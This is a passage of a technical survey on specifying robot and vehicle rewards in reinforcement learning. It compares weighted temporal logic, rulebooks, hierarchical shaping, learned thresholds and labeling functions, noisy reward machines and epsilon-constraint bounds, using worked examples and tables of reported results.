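| speed margin multiplied by 4 | 1.76 m/s | 1.01 m/s |
| weight 4 on speed, 1 on distance | 1.50 m/s | 1.01 m/s |

The table assumes distances in meters. If the designer switches to centimeters and keeps the weights at 4 and 1, the top speed in the feasible task falls from 1.50 to 1.21 m/s, and the robot stops 19.9 cm from the target instead of 12.5 cm. The declared weights only multiply the scale set by the choice of units, so the designer still has to normalize the margins.

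Mehdipour and colleagues see their logic as mainly useful for tasks whose requirements cannot all be satisfied. For example, a car must reach a green area within 7 steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of that lane. One route crosses the blocked stretch and another leaves the lane. Under a weighted form of the arithmetic-geometric mean, each route's score on the requirement it breaks is −2/8 times that requirement's weight. Leaving the lane is therefore the better route if avoiding the blockage has a larger weight than staying in the lane.

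Weights on time steps can express a preference for early success. For example, three signals that all have a robustness of 1 under the usual definition of "eventually" score 0.133, 0.300 and 0.666 when the weight halves at each step.

Their control experiment is a mild test of the weights. A simulated robot had to visit region A or region B, then region C, while avoiding an unsafe square. A and B were mirror images from the starting point, so any preference could break the tie, and the robot went to whichever had weight 2 instead of 1. All the regions were positions in one plane, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weight of 2 balances unlike quantities. The optimizer also subtracted 0.05 times the control effort from the robustness, and this 0.05 is an ordinary reward coefficient outside the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing the weights to future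 work.

### Scaling functions for a verified vehicle model

A function applied to a margin can express more than a constant weight. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, use such functions for rewards that they derive from a verified model of a vehicle. The model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines a controller's discrete choices with continuous motion. Their method works as follows:

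1. An engineer writes the model and proves with a theorem prover that it is safe.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a monitor, a formula made of inequalities that checks whether the model permits a given action.
3. The minimum and maximum turn the monitor into a robustness value.
4. The agent receives its ordinary reward for making progress. If its action violates the monitor, the negative robustness is added as a penalty.

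Qian and Mitsch object that the monitor merges limits on acceleration, speed and position into one number despite their different units. The model also does not specify the limits' relative importance. A car whose brakes are better than those in the model "violates" the braking limit, but this matters far less than speeding.

They therefore let the designer apply a scaling function C to the robustness r of the whole monitor or of chosen parts. C must map zero to zero and preserve the sign of every other value, which is the same condition under which rescaling leaves labels unchanged. They give three examples.

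| Purpose | C(r) when the monitor holds (r > 0) | C(r) otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| punish violations strongly | r | r³ |
| encourage driving close to a limit | 1/r | r |
| encourage a set distance from a limit | exp(−(r − 1.5)²) | r |

All three depend on units. Cubing strengthens a penalty only if the violation is larger than 1. A car that is 0.5 m/s over the limit has r = −0.5, and the cube is −0.125, a quarter of the original penalty. In kilometers per hour the same violation is −1.8, and its cube is −5.8, more than three times the original. The second function has no upper bound, so a margin of 0.01 gives 100 and a margin of 0.001 gives 1,000. A learner that follows it is rewarded for driving as close to the speed limit as it can, where a small error would put the car over.

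A fourth example, used in the experiments, avoids the problem with small violations. It takes the cube root of speeding violations smaller than 1 and the cube of larger ones, so the penalty is never smaller than the violation. Exceeding the limit by half a meter per second now gives −0.79. The amount of amplification still depends on the units, since the function multiplies this violation by 1.6 in meters per second and by 3.2 in kilometers per hour.

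#### Results on a simulated road

Qian and Mitsch tested the method in LongiControl, a simulator in which a car controls its acceleration on a road with changing speed limits. The benchmark's own reward is a weighted sum of penalties for slow driving, energy use, jerk and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty and kept the other three penalties and their weights.

Of the two encoded rules, the sensible one requires the car to meet the next speed limit before that limit's zone begins. The other requires the car to meet the current limit by the end of its zone, and is deliberately odd to show that the monitor can influence behavior.

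| Reward | Rule | Epochs until convergence | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark's weighted sum | none | 3,000 | most aggressive driving |
| unscaled penalty | next limit | 1,250 | some agents too fast when the next limit was lower |
| unscaled penalty | end of zone | 1,750 | no monitor violations |
| penalty with scaled speed terms | end of zone | 3,000 | violations on entering the 40 km/h zone |
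| potential-based version | end of zone | 2,250 | no monitor violations |

The scaled penalty had the clearest effect on behavior. The car aimed for 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h zone, as the odd rule requires, but kept doing so too far into the next zone. Of the three rewards built on that rule, only this one produced an agent that violated the monitor. Preserving the sign guarantees the same monitor verdict on each action, but the agent may still choose actions that violate the monitor if the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. Qian and Mitsch acknowledge that the balance depends on the relative size of the two rewards.

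The training speeds are harder to interpret, because the benchmark agent used a learning rate ten times that of the others. For now, the scaling functions are part of the reward code. Qian and Mitsch plan to let engineers write them into the formal model as annotations, which would bring them closer to being part of the specification.

### Rules in order

A designer who distrusts numerical weights can rank the requirements instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced one formalism for this, the rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score of zero or more, and an order ranks the rules by importance. The order can be partial, leaving some rules unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a rule can also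 measure comfort or efficiency, and that its violation score may be derived from first principles or learned.

If the rules are completely ordered, two trajectories are compared only on the highest-ranked rule where they differ, just as two words are alphabetized by the first letter where they differ. This never requires weighing a speed against a distance, so changing units doesn't affect the result.

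The order of the rules, however, affects how trajectories are ranked. Censi and colleagues rank four trajectories, a to d, under four rules. One order of the rules gives the ranking b, c, d, a, and swapping the two middle rules gives c, d, b, a. Merging two rules of equal rank into one score still requires an exchange rate between their violations.

For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies weighted rewards as a main source of difficulty and proposes rulebooks as an alternative. It reports that rulebooks have worked in the planning modules of autonomous vehicles, even with only a few critical rules. A planner can compare candidate trajectories in pairs, but most reinforcement learning needs a single number for each step or run.

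### What strict priority does to margins

The running example shows why an order alone isn't enough. Suppose speed comes first and the designer ranks runs by their raw margins. Every increase in u lowers the speed margin, so u = 0 is the only best choice. The distance rule then has no influence, and the robot does not move. If distance comes first, u = 1 is best and the robot breaks the speed limit. Either order violates one of the two requirements, even though the task is feasible.

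The lower-priority rule can affect the result only if the higher-priority rule gives the same score to every run that satisfies it. A violation score does this if it is zero for every run within the speed limit. All values of u up to 0.9 then tie on speed, and the next rule determines which is used. If that rule is to get as close as possible to the target, the robot drives at the limit of 1.8 m/s and comes within 5 cm of it.

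The specification contains no weights, but the speed limit now determines the trade-off. Lowering the limit by 0.1 m/s leaves the robot 2.5 cm further away. Speed already has absolute priority, so a designer who finds the approach too fast can't make speed slightly more important and can only lower the limit.

If the requirements conflict, as they do with the limit at 1.0 m/s, the order itself affects the result. Putting speed first gives u = 0.5, with the robot at the limit and 25 cm from the target. Putting distance first gives u = 0.6, with the robot 20 cm away at 1.2 m/s. Under the robustness reward, the units determined where u fell in the range from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas here the designer has knowingly chosen one end of it.

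The difficulty returns with noise. If every policy has some chance of speeding, exact ties are rare, and a tiny difference in that chance outweighs any difference in distance. The designer then needs another threshold, such as a 1% chance of speeding, below which the higher-priority rule is ignored.

There is also a mathematical obstacle to turning a strict order into one score. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a system with three states and two successive choices. The first reward pays for one option in the first choice, and the second reward pays for one option in the second. If p and q are the probabilities that a policy takes the paying options, its expected rewards are p and 0.99q, and the policy can set them independently. Suppose a single score ranked policies by p and used q only to break ties. The argument that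 no such score exists, a standard one in the theory of preferences, goes as follows:

1. For each p, the score at q = 1 is higher than at q = 0, so there is an interval between the two scores.
2. Every policy with a larger p outranks every policy with a smaller one, so the intervals for different values of p do not overlap.
3. Each interval contains a fraction, and no two intervals share one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, which is a contradiction.

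The obstacle disappears when the higher rule has only finitely many grades, such as satisfied and violated. A threshold creates exactly such grades.

### Safety, target and comfort

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, turn a partial order into a reward for reinforcement learning. They infer the order from the type of each requirement, not from demonstrations. The designer writes every requirement with one of four keywords:

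- "ensure" marks a safety requirement, which must always hold;
- "achieve" or "conquer" marks the target, which the agent must reach once or reach and keep, and each task has exactly one;
- "encourage" marks a comfort requirement, which should hold as often as possible.

Safety ranks above the target, which ranks above comfort. In the driving task, a car must never hit a wall, must complete a lap, and should meet five comfort requirements on its position, speed, steering and controls.

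Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. For safety it is 1 or 0. For the others it is 1 whenever the predicate holds, and otherwise falls in proportion to the violation, reaching 0 at the largest possible one. This divides every shortfall by a range. Each score is then multiplied by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, and the products are added up. With one requirement per class, the sum is

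Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C,

where S, T and C are the safety, target and comfort scores. The agent receives a base reward of 1 whenever the target predicate holds, plus the change in Ψ from one state to the next. This use of a function of the state, called a potential, is known as potential-based shaping.

If S is 0, the whole sum is 0, so a safe state always scores higher than an unsafe one. But T is continuous, so comfort can outweigh progress. In the driving task, T is the fraction of the lap completed. A car halfway round with all five comfort requirements satisfied has Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. A car 90% of the way round with comfort scores of 0.2 has Ψ = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. With a single comfort requirement, the values would be 2.0 and 2.08, and the second car would score higher. The number of comfort requirements the designer lists therefore acts as a weight.

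Berducci and colleagues prove that the shaping leaves the optimal policy of the base reward unchanged. That reward depends only on the target, so in theory the comfort requirements guide training without changing which policy is best. Without discounting, the changes in Ψ over an episode add up to its final value minus its initial value, so the intermediate values cancel. But they trained with a discount factor of 0.99. If their code follows the printed formula, about 1% of each intermediate Ψ remains as an ordinary reward, so comfort slightly affects the objective.

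#### The experiments

They compared their reward with four others on five simulated tasks, running each trained policy for 50 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes that met both the safety and target requirements. The robustness reward is from Li and colleagues.

| Task | Hierarchical | Weighted sum, equal weights | Weighted sum, decreasing weights | Benchmark's own reward | Robustness |
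|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 73 | 69 | 75 | 74 | 32 |
| Following another car | 99 | 73 | 81 | 97 | 12 |
| Moon landing with an obstacle | 91 | 91 | 91 | 72 | 0 |
| Two-legged walking | 96 | 40 | 43 | 99 | 45 |
| Walking over obstacles | 85 | 3 | 3 | 29 | 0 |

The hierarchical reward was the only one that did well on every task. Berducci and colleagues say robustness did poorly because one requirement masked the others, and that this can happen even after proper normalization.

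They also conclude that weighted sums are sensitive to the choice of weights, but the two weighted sums never differ by more than 8 percentage points. Giving safety the largest weight and comfort the smallest made little difference. The advantage of the hierarchical reward may come from multiplying the scores, from the shaping or from both. Training the same method with its classes in a different order would show how much the priorities contribute.

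The hierarchy doesn't rank requirements within a class, such as the comfort requirements in the driving task. Adding these requirements raised the share of time the car spent below its maximum comfortable speed from 36% to 99%, and the share with smooth controls from 32% to 70%. But the share spent above its minimum speed fell from 89% to 48%. The car could have respected both speed limits, which were 2.0 and 3.5 m/s, but it learned to drive slowly.

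The comfort thresholds also influence the result. For the moon lander, any tilt up to 60 degrees counted as comfortable, and the lander stayed within that limit 99% of the time whether or not the reward included comfort. For the walking robot, the limit was 5 degrees, and including comfort in the reward raised the share of time within it from 33% to 80%.

In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) extend the method to eight tasks and test policies on small physical race cars. In one new task, a cart must let its pole lean to pass under an obstacle, so comfort conflicts with the target. They report that the method ignores comfort requirements in such conflicts and benefits from them elsewhere, without manual parameter tuning. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) separates the classes further by making safety a constraint on the policy and using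 the hierarchical reward only for the target and comfort.

To compare methods, Berducci and colleagues score each episode with 1 for safety, 1/2 for the target and up to 1/4 for comfort. They prove that an episode satisfying a higher-priority class always scores higher than one that doesn't, if the two agree on all classes above it. Fixed weights implement a strict order here because safety and target are either satisfied or not. The guarantee holds for single episodes but not for averages. Leaving comfort aside, a policy that is always safe but never reaches the target averages 1.0. A policy that reaches it safely in 70% of episodes and crashes in the other 30% averages 1.05.

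### Are declared priorities still weights?

A critic can say that these methods bring back the tuning that logic was supposed to remove. Weighted signal temporal logic has explicit coefficients, and Qian and Mitsch reshape the reward with functions chosen by hand. Even Berducci and colleagues describe their potential as a "weighted sum", though its weights change with the state. Strict priority has no weights, but the designer still decides how to trade off requirements when setting the thresholds.

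Defenders can accept most of this and reply that reviewers can at least inspect a declared weight. A reviewer who sees a 4 beside the speed requirement can ask why it is 4, whereas nobody reviewing a formula would notice that using centimeters had made distance a hundred times as influential. The software that accompanies *HPRS* keeps the requirements and their constants in a text file, separate from the training code. An explicit list also makes omissions easier to spot. The review of driving rewards found that they consistently leave out economic costs such as fuel.

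Writing weights into the specification makes them visible, but the coefficients in Li and colleagues' weighted sum for the robot arm were also written down, and nobody could tell from the task what they should be. A priority order is easier to question. A customer can say whether a late delivery is better than a collision without knowing anything about rewards, and an engineer can check two recorded runs against the answer. With weights of 4 and 1, the customer would also need to know the units and ranges of both margins to predict what the robot will do.

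## The view that thresholds and labels should be learned from data

On this view, the designer should collect demonstrations or labeled examples and let an algorithm estimate a threshold, such as where "at the goal" begins, rather than make one up. People can often show a robot what they want, or recognize it in a recording, without being able to give a number.

### Formulas with unknown thresholds

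In parametric temporal logic, thresholds are unknowns. For example, "eventually distance below 0.2" becomes "eventually distance below θ", and an algorithm searches for a value of θ that makes the formula fit the data.

Suppose a task is to finish within θ of a goal, and three demonstrations end 3, 4 and 6 cm away. Every threshold above 6 cm fits all three, whether it is 6.1 cm or a kilometer. Additional successful demonstrations can't determine θ, because they can only raise its lower bound. A learning algorithm therefore needs an extra rule, a tightness criterion, to pick one value.

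The simplest criterion is to choose the smallest threshold that fits, just above 6 cm, which treats the demonstrator's worst run as the limit of what is acceptable. If final distances are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, this is also the maximum-likelihood choice, because the likelihood of the three observations is 1/θ³, which is highest at the smallest possible θ. But under the same assumption, the worst of three runs is on average three quarters of the true limit, and correcting for that gives 8 cm. A skilled demonstrator who aims for the center may never come near the limit, in which case both estimates are too low.

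In the running example, suppose the demonstrator drives at u = 0.7 and u = 0.85. The closest distances are 15 and 7.5 cm, and the top speeds are 1.4 and 1.7 m/s. The tightest thresholds that fit both drives are 15 cm and 1.7 m/s, which allow only u from 0.7 to 0.85, while the original task allowed u from 0.6 to 0.9.

Failed runs narrow the range from the other side. If a run that ended 9 cm away was unacceptable, θ lies between 6 and 9 cm, though the data still don't determine where. With several thresholds, a failure may also be ambiguous. A run that stopped 30 cm away after moving at 2.5 m/s may have broken the distance limit, the speed limit or both.

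### Learning a formula from demonstrations

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn the formula and its thresholds together. They assume that the task reward is known, such as a reward for approaching a goal, and that the demonstrator also respects an unknown constraint. Their method alternates between finding a constraint and training a policy:

1. For each state variable, the algorithm forms the predicates "below θ" and "above θ" and combines them in short patterns such as "always" and "until". Ten variables would give 860 formulas, so it uses a subset of the variables. It also adds some longer random formulas.
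2. A randomized optimizer fits the thresholds of each formula to maximize a score. The score is zero if any demonstration violates the formula. Otherwise, it is the share of earlier policies' trajectories that violate it.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the formulas with the best scores, after a penalty for length, and makes new ones by swapping, replacing and inserting parts.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the task reward while satisfying the best formula. Trajectories from this policy that satisfy the formula join the set that the next formula should exclude.

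At the end, the method returns the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

The tightness criterion is the score in step 2, which Cho and colleagues chose. In the example with three demonstrations, suppose an earlier policy stopped 9 cm from the goal. Every threshold between 6 and 9 cm then gets a perfect score, and the optimizer might return 8 cm. Whether the threshold tightens further depends on the task reward. If stopping early earns more reward, the next policy stops just inside 8 cm and the range shrinks again. If getting closer earns more, new policies provide no examples near the limit, and the threshold stays at 8 cm.

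The method treats the excluded trajectories as wrong because a policy produced them, although nobody has judged them unacceptable. The learned constraint can therefore be too strict, ruling out acceptable ways of doing the task that the demonstrator happened not to use.

#### How close the thresholds came

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table compares examples of the learned formulas with the constraints that the demonstrations obeyed. The last column counts only runs that satisfied the learned formula, so it reflects errors in the formula, not the policy.

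| Task | True thresholds | Learned thresholds | Runs that broke the true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red regions always, and blue ones until reaching green | red 0.2, blue 0.25, green 0.08 | 0.205, 0.267, 0.081 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.061, 0.049, 0.041 | 18.5% |
| Press on a surface only between two points | force 0.05 outside, 1.6 between | 0.062, 1.661 | 0% |
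| Insert a peg while keeping it supported | tilt 34.88° and 4.217°, gaps 0.0053 and 0.0072 | 34.68° and 0.241°, 0.0055 and 0.0072 | 11.2% |

Most of the learned thresholds are close to the true values. Both avoidance distances in the first task are too large, as expected when thresholds are fitted tightly to demonstrations that leave some extra room. The large error is in the peg task, where the gripper must support the peg until its tilt falls below 4.217 degrees. The learned threshold is 0.241 degrees, which requires the gripper to support the peg for longer.

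The second task has accurate thresholds but the most violations. Cho and colleagues also report the average shortfall in robustness. Divided by the share of violating runs, it comes to about 0.19 per violating run, compared with 0.002 in the first task. Threshold errors of 0.001 can't account for a shortfall that large. The likelier cause is the structure of the learned formula, which uses nested "until" operators to express the order. A robot that starts at red satisfies the formula without visiting green or blue.

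The experiments also included three methods that learn numerical limits on single states and actions, and two that infer a reward with several levels from the demonstrations. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every training environment, although its rate still reached 32.5% on the first navigation task. In new environments, the other methods violated the constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception. ILCL again had the lowest rate, but it was 63.3% on the peg task. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to their training method, which allows some violations in return for more reward, and note that most of the violations were small.

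These comparisons support learning constraints that refer to time, but none of them is between learned and hand-picked thresholds. The experimenters also fixed the true thresholds in advance, so there was a definite number to recover, whereas a human demonstrator may not have a definite threshold.

Scales matter again during policy training. The penalty for violating the formula combines a fixed amount with the robustness shortfall, up to a cap. The designer chooses the cap and the mixing weight. In the peg task, the shortfall compares angles with lengths, so their units influence training even though the optimizer fitted every threshold.

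### Learning the labeling function

A threshold can be fitted only if there is a quantity to compare with it, and a property such as "the towel is folded" may not have one. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) therefore train a neural network to act as the whole labeling function, using recorded trajectories that list the true propositions at every step. The trained network can supply labels to any reward machine that uses the same propositions. A policy then learns from the resulting rewards without seeing the true labels.

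The researchers tested this in two environments. One was a grid of 64 cells containing six colored shapes, with data from 5,000 trajectories of 100 random moves each. The other was a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes, with 350 trajectories they recorded by steering the robot themselves. The 11 propositions for this environment covered which drawers were open, which boxes the robot was lifting and which box was in which drawer.

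A reward machine gives no reward until a label changes, and random movements rarely lift a box. Li, Klassen and colleagues therefore also learn separate estimates of how soon the agent could make each proposition true or false. Each estimate is a discounted value between 0 and 1, so opening a drawer and lifting a box are measured on the same time-based scale. The method takes the minimum of these values for "and" and the maximum for "or", as robustness does. The minimum can be too optimistic, because two propositions may each be easy to achieve alone but impossible together.

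The table gives average returns under the true labels.

| Task | Best trajectory in the data | Learned labels and progress estimates | Learned labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects, ordered by color | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Visit three colors in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
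| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The method also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recorded trajectory involved deliberately handling more than one. Networks that learned whole tasks from the same data, without building them up from propositions, failed on almost every task.

However, Li, Klassen and colleagues labeled the data with a function they wrote by hand. That function defined how high a box must be to count as lifted, and the network learned to reproduce that definition. The researchers point out that human annotators could provide the labels instead. Their experiments show that a modest amount of labeled data is enough to reproduce a definition, but they don't test what happens when annotators disagree about the definition.

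They also warn that an agent could behave harmfully if it interprets the propositions differently from what humans intended, and they leave the effect of ambiguous propositions to future work. One of the comparison methods, which predicted rewards for whole tasks, failed in a related way. In the robot environment, its policy earned high rewards by the network's estimate but almost none under the true labels.

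### Acting on uncertain labels

A learned detector usually gives a degree of confidence, but an ordinary reward machine needs a definite label. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, and it assigns a 60% probability of gold to a cell that contains pyrite. With a cut-off of 50%, the reward machine records that the robot has gold, and the error carries over into every later state of the machine. A cut-off of 70% would correct this cell, but it would also reject real gold wherever the detector was only 60% confident.

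The alternative is to keep a belief, a probability for each state of the machine, much as Bozkurt and colleagues do. Without time limits or split branches, the update at each step is:

new probability of state q = sum of (old probability of q′) × (probability of labels σ), over all pairs q′ and σ for which δ(q′, σ) = q.

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the choice of detector does not change which behavior is optimal, although a good detector can make that behavior easier to learn. The result relies on rewards from the true labeling function during training, so someone still has to define what counts as gold, even if the robot can work without that definition after training.

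*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example in an office of 108 cells, where a robot must fetch coffee and take it to a desk. Two cells have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. Because so few cells have coffee, false alarms are common compared with correct detections. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is there is

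(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

The belief therefore becomes about 65% "has coffee" and 35% "no coffee yet". These probabilities come from the sensor's error rates and how common coffee machines are, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues assumed noise of fixed width.

Belief updates can also count the same evidence more than once. If the robot stays in the same cell and the sensor reports coffee twice more, the probability of "has coffee" rises to 0.88 and then 0.96. The robot has learned nothing new, but the update treats each report as independent evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues identified this problem and avoided it by training a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history, which requires correct labels during training. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses the simpler update in its experiments and reports little practical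 harm from it.

#### Where a cut-off remains

The method in that paper, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine from noisy histories. It matched a correct handmade machine on most of six navigation tasks, three of them with continuous states. With sensors at 80% confidence, it could learn to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and collapsed at five. Longer tasks give more opportunities for detection errors, so few complete histories are free of them.

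One experiment compared beliefs with a cut-off when every relevant sensor had 80% confidence. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, so Prob-IRM could not learn a machine. A designer who uses a cut-off has to know how confident the detector will be, because a cut-off that suits one detector may fail completely with another.

Beliefs remove that cut-off, but Prob-IRM still has another, which ends an episode once the combined probability of success and failure reaches 0.5. If noise added a 0.2% chance of false completion at each step, the total would pass 0.5 after about 350 steps, and episodes in the coffee task can last 500. With noise in all the relevant sensors, the learned machine did better than the handmade one because the handmade one let false probability build up faster and could end episodes early.

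Prob-IRM has other chosen numbers, including a budget that sets how much unexplained data counts against a simpler machine. The default is 3,200. Budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve one of the tasks reliably. The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether an episode ended in success or failure. A human supervisor might decide this, and that person's standard would then determine what the machine learns.

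Learned detectors caused more difficulty than simulated sensor noise. In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes supplied the labels. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect detector, averaged 0.95 for mail but only 0.59 for cells the robot had to avoid. Policies trained with these labels did not reach the best performance, even with the correct handmade machine.

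### Learning which requirement matters more

Demonstrations can also be used to estimate the priorities between requirements. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, start from a list of temporal-logic requirements whose thresholds are already fixed. Earlier work asked experts to rank such requirements by hand. Their algorithm infers the ranking from how well the demonstrations satisfy each one:

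1. It computes the robustness of every requirement in every demonstration and normalizes the values with tanh or a piecewise linear function. Human ratings can replace robustness where a requirement is hard to formalize.
2. For each demonstration, it places one requirement above another if its score is higher by at least ε, a tunable number.
3. It averages these differences over all the demonstrations, cancels those that point in opposite directions and drops any that are smaller than ε.
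4. Each requirement gets a weight equal to the total number of requirements minus the number ranked above it. The weighted sum of the scores ranks the demonstrations, and the ranking is used to construct a reward.

Puranic and colleagues report that the resulting policies were similar to those from manual rankings, and that the learned order matched the order given by participants in a simulated driving study.

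The method assumes that demonstrators satisfy important requirements by larger margins. But a large margin may only mean that a requirement was easy to meet, such as keeping clear of other cars on an empty road. The inferred order also depends on scale. In a demonstration of the running example at u = 0.75, the margins are 0.075 m for distance and 0.3 m/s for speed. After tanh they are 0.07 and 0.29, so with ε = 0.1 speed gets a weight of 2 and distance a weight of 1. If distance is measured in centimeters, its margin in the same demonstration is 7.5, which becomes almost exactly 1 after tanh, and distance gets the weight of 2 instead.

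Thresholds also affect the order. With distance in meters, relaxing the distance requirement from 0.2 to 0.6 m increases its margin to 0.475 m and moves distance ahead of speed. A requirement can therefore count for more when it is made less demanding.

### What people still have to choose

Labeled examples reflect the standards of the people who labeled them. Suppose one annotator accepts parts up to 5 cm from a mark, another accepts them up to 8 cm, and each labels half of the data. A well-calibrated classifier will give a probability near 1 below 5 cm, about 0.5 between 5 and 8 cm, and near 0 beyond that. A cut-off of 0.4 then gives a tolerance of 8 cm, and a cut-off of 0.6 gives 5 cm. If the stricter annotator labels three quarters of the data, the probability between 5 and 8 cm drops to 0.25, and even a cut-off of 0.4 gives a tolerance of 5 cm.

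A confidence cut-off also has a direct connection to weights. Let F be the cost of wrongly labeling a proposition true, and M the cost of wrongly labeling it false. If the proposition is true with probability p, the label "true" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and the label "false" has an expected cost of pM. The label "true" is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M).

A cut-off of 0.5 gives equal weight to a false "at the goal" and a missed one, while a cut-off of 0.9 gives the false one nine times the weight. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, as with coefficients in a reward. The training loss involves a similar choice, since weighting missed detections more heavily shifts the classifier's boundary.

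Learning still helps the designer because annotators can judge recordings that they couldn't describe with an inequality. A developer can also measure how often two annotators disagree, or test a classifier on examples it has not seen. When the output is a formula, as in ILCL, an engineer can check the learned thresholds, which isn't possible with a neural labeling function.

When a threshold depends on a physical quantity that can be measured, measuring it is better than inferring it from demonstrations. Three runs that end 3, 4 and 6 cm from a mark are weak evidence about a slot that someone could measure with a ruler. A folded towel has no such measurement, so labeled examples may be the only practical specification, and the annotators' idea of "neatly folded" becomes the threshold.

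## Does moving a threshold do what changing a weight does?

Lowering the running example's speed limit from 1.8 to 1.2 m/s may make the robot slower, and so may raising a penalty on speed. If thresholds define the task, lowering the limit changes the task. Critics reply that both changes only shift the trade-off between speed and distance.

### A bound and its implied weight

The epsilon-constraint method, from multi-objective optimization, minimizes one cost and puts an upper bound on each of the others. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits it to Haimes and colleagues (1971). In the running example, a designer could ask the robot to get as close to the target as possible with a top speed of at most c. Getting closer takes more speed, so the best choice is to drive at the limit:

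u = c/2  and  d = 0.5 − 0.25c.

Each extra 0.1 m/s brings the robot 2.5 cm closer, as it does under strict priority for speed. This rate, 0.25 m per m/s, is the bound's Lagrange multiplier. It means that 1 m/s counts as much as 0.25 m, which implies a weight ratio of 1 to 4 between speed and distance.

A weighted sum with this ratio does not produce the same behavior. As the comparison with robustness showed, every value of u scores the same at exactly this ratio, and any other ratio makes u = 0 or u = 1 the best choice. Setting the speed limit can make any value in between the best choice. The implied ratio is 1 to 4 whether the limit is 1.2 or 1.8 m/s, so moving the limit changes what the robot does without changing the implied weights.

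The table compares this straight-line trade-off with two curved ones, keeping the weight on distance at 1.

| Closest distance in meters | Implied weight on speed, limit 1.2 m/s | Implied weight on speed, limit 1.8 m/s | Best choice for a weighted sum with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5(1 − u)² | 0.20 | 0.05 | same u as under the limit |
| 0.5(1 − u) | 0.25 | 0.25 | every u ties |
| 0.5(1 − u²) | 0.30 | 0.45 | u = 0 |

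With d = 0.5(1 − u)², extra speed brings diminishing returns, and raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s has exactly the same effect as dividing the weight on speed by 4. With d = 0.5(1 − u²), extra speed brings increasing returns, and no weights make an intermediate speed the best choice. Bounds can still select one, because optimizing under bounds, known as the epsilon-constraint method, also reaches the non-convex parts of a trade-off. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls this method easier to control than gradually changing weights.

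Bounds also don't depend on units the way weights do. If the programmer records distance in centimeters, the multiplier becomes 25 cm for each m/s, but the best u is still c/2. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) lists not having to normalize the objectives as one of the method's advantages.

The link between a bound and a weight breaks down in three situations:

- The bound is slack. The robot's top speed never exceeds 2 m/s, so a limit of 2.5 m/s has no effect and its multiplier is zero. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reports that inactive bounds make it harder to choose suitable values in practice.
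- The task is infeasible. If the robot must also come within 0.2 m, a limit of 1.0 m/s leaves no permitted u, so there is no best choice and no multiplier. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025) warns that suitable bounds become harder to choose as the number of objectives grows.
- The reward depends only on satisfaction. Lowering the limit from 1.8 to 1.7 m/s narrows the satisfying range to 0.6 < u < 0.85, but a robot at u = 0.75 has no reason to change. The objective contains no second cost to trade against speed.

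A robustness reward behaves differently because changing a threshold also shifts the margin. With the original limits and distance in meters, the best u is 0.84. Lowering the speed limit from 1.8 to 1.7 m/s moves it to 0.80, and so does doubling the distance margin while keeping the original speed limit. The two changes therefore have the same effect on the trained robot, but only the lower limit makes a run at 1.75 m/s count as a failure.

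### Bounds on averages

Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to policies by maximizing one expected reward while keeping others above chosen levels. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) argues that tuning weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no simple relation to the value the final policy attains. A bound lets the designer set a minimum for that value directly.

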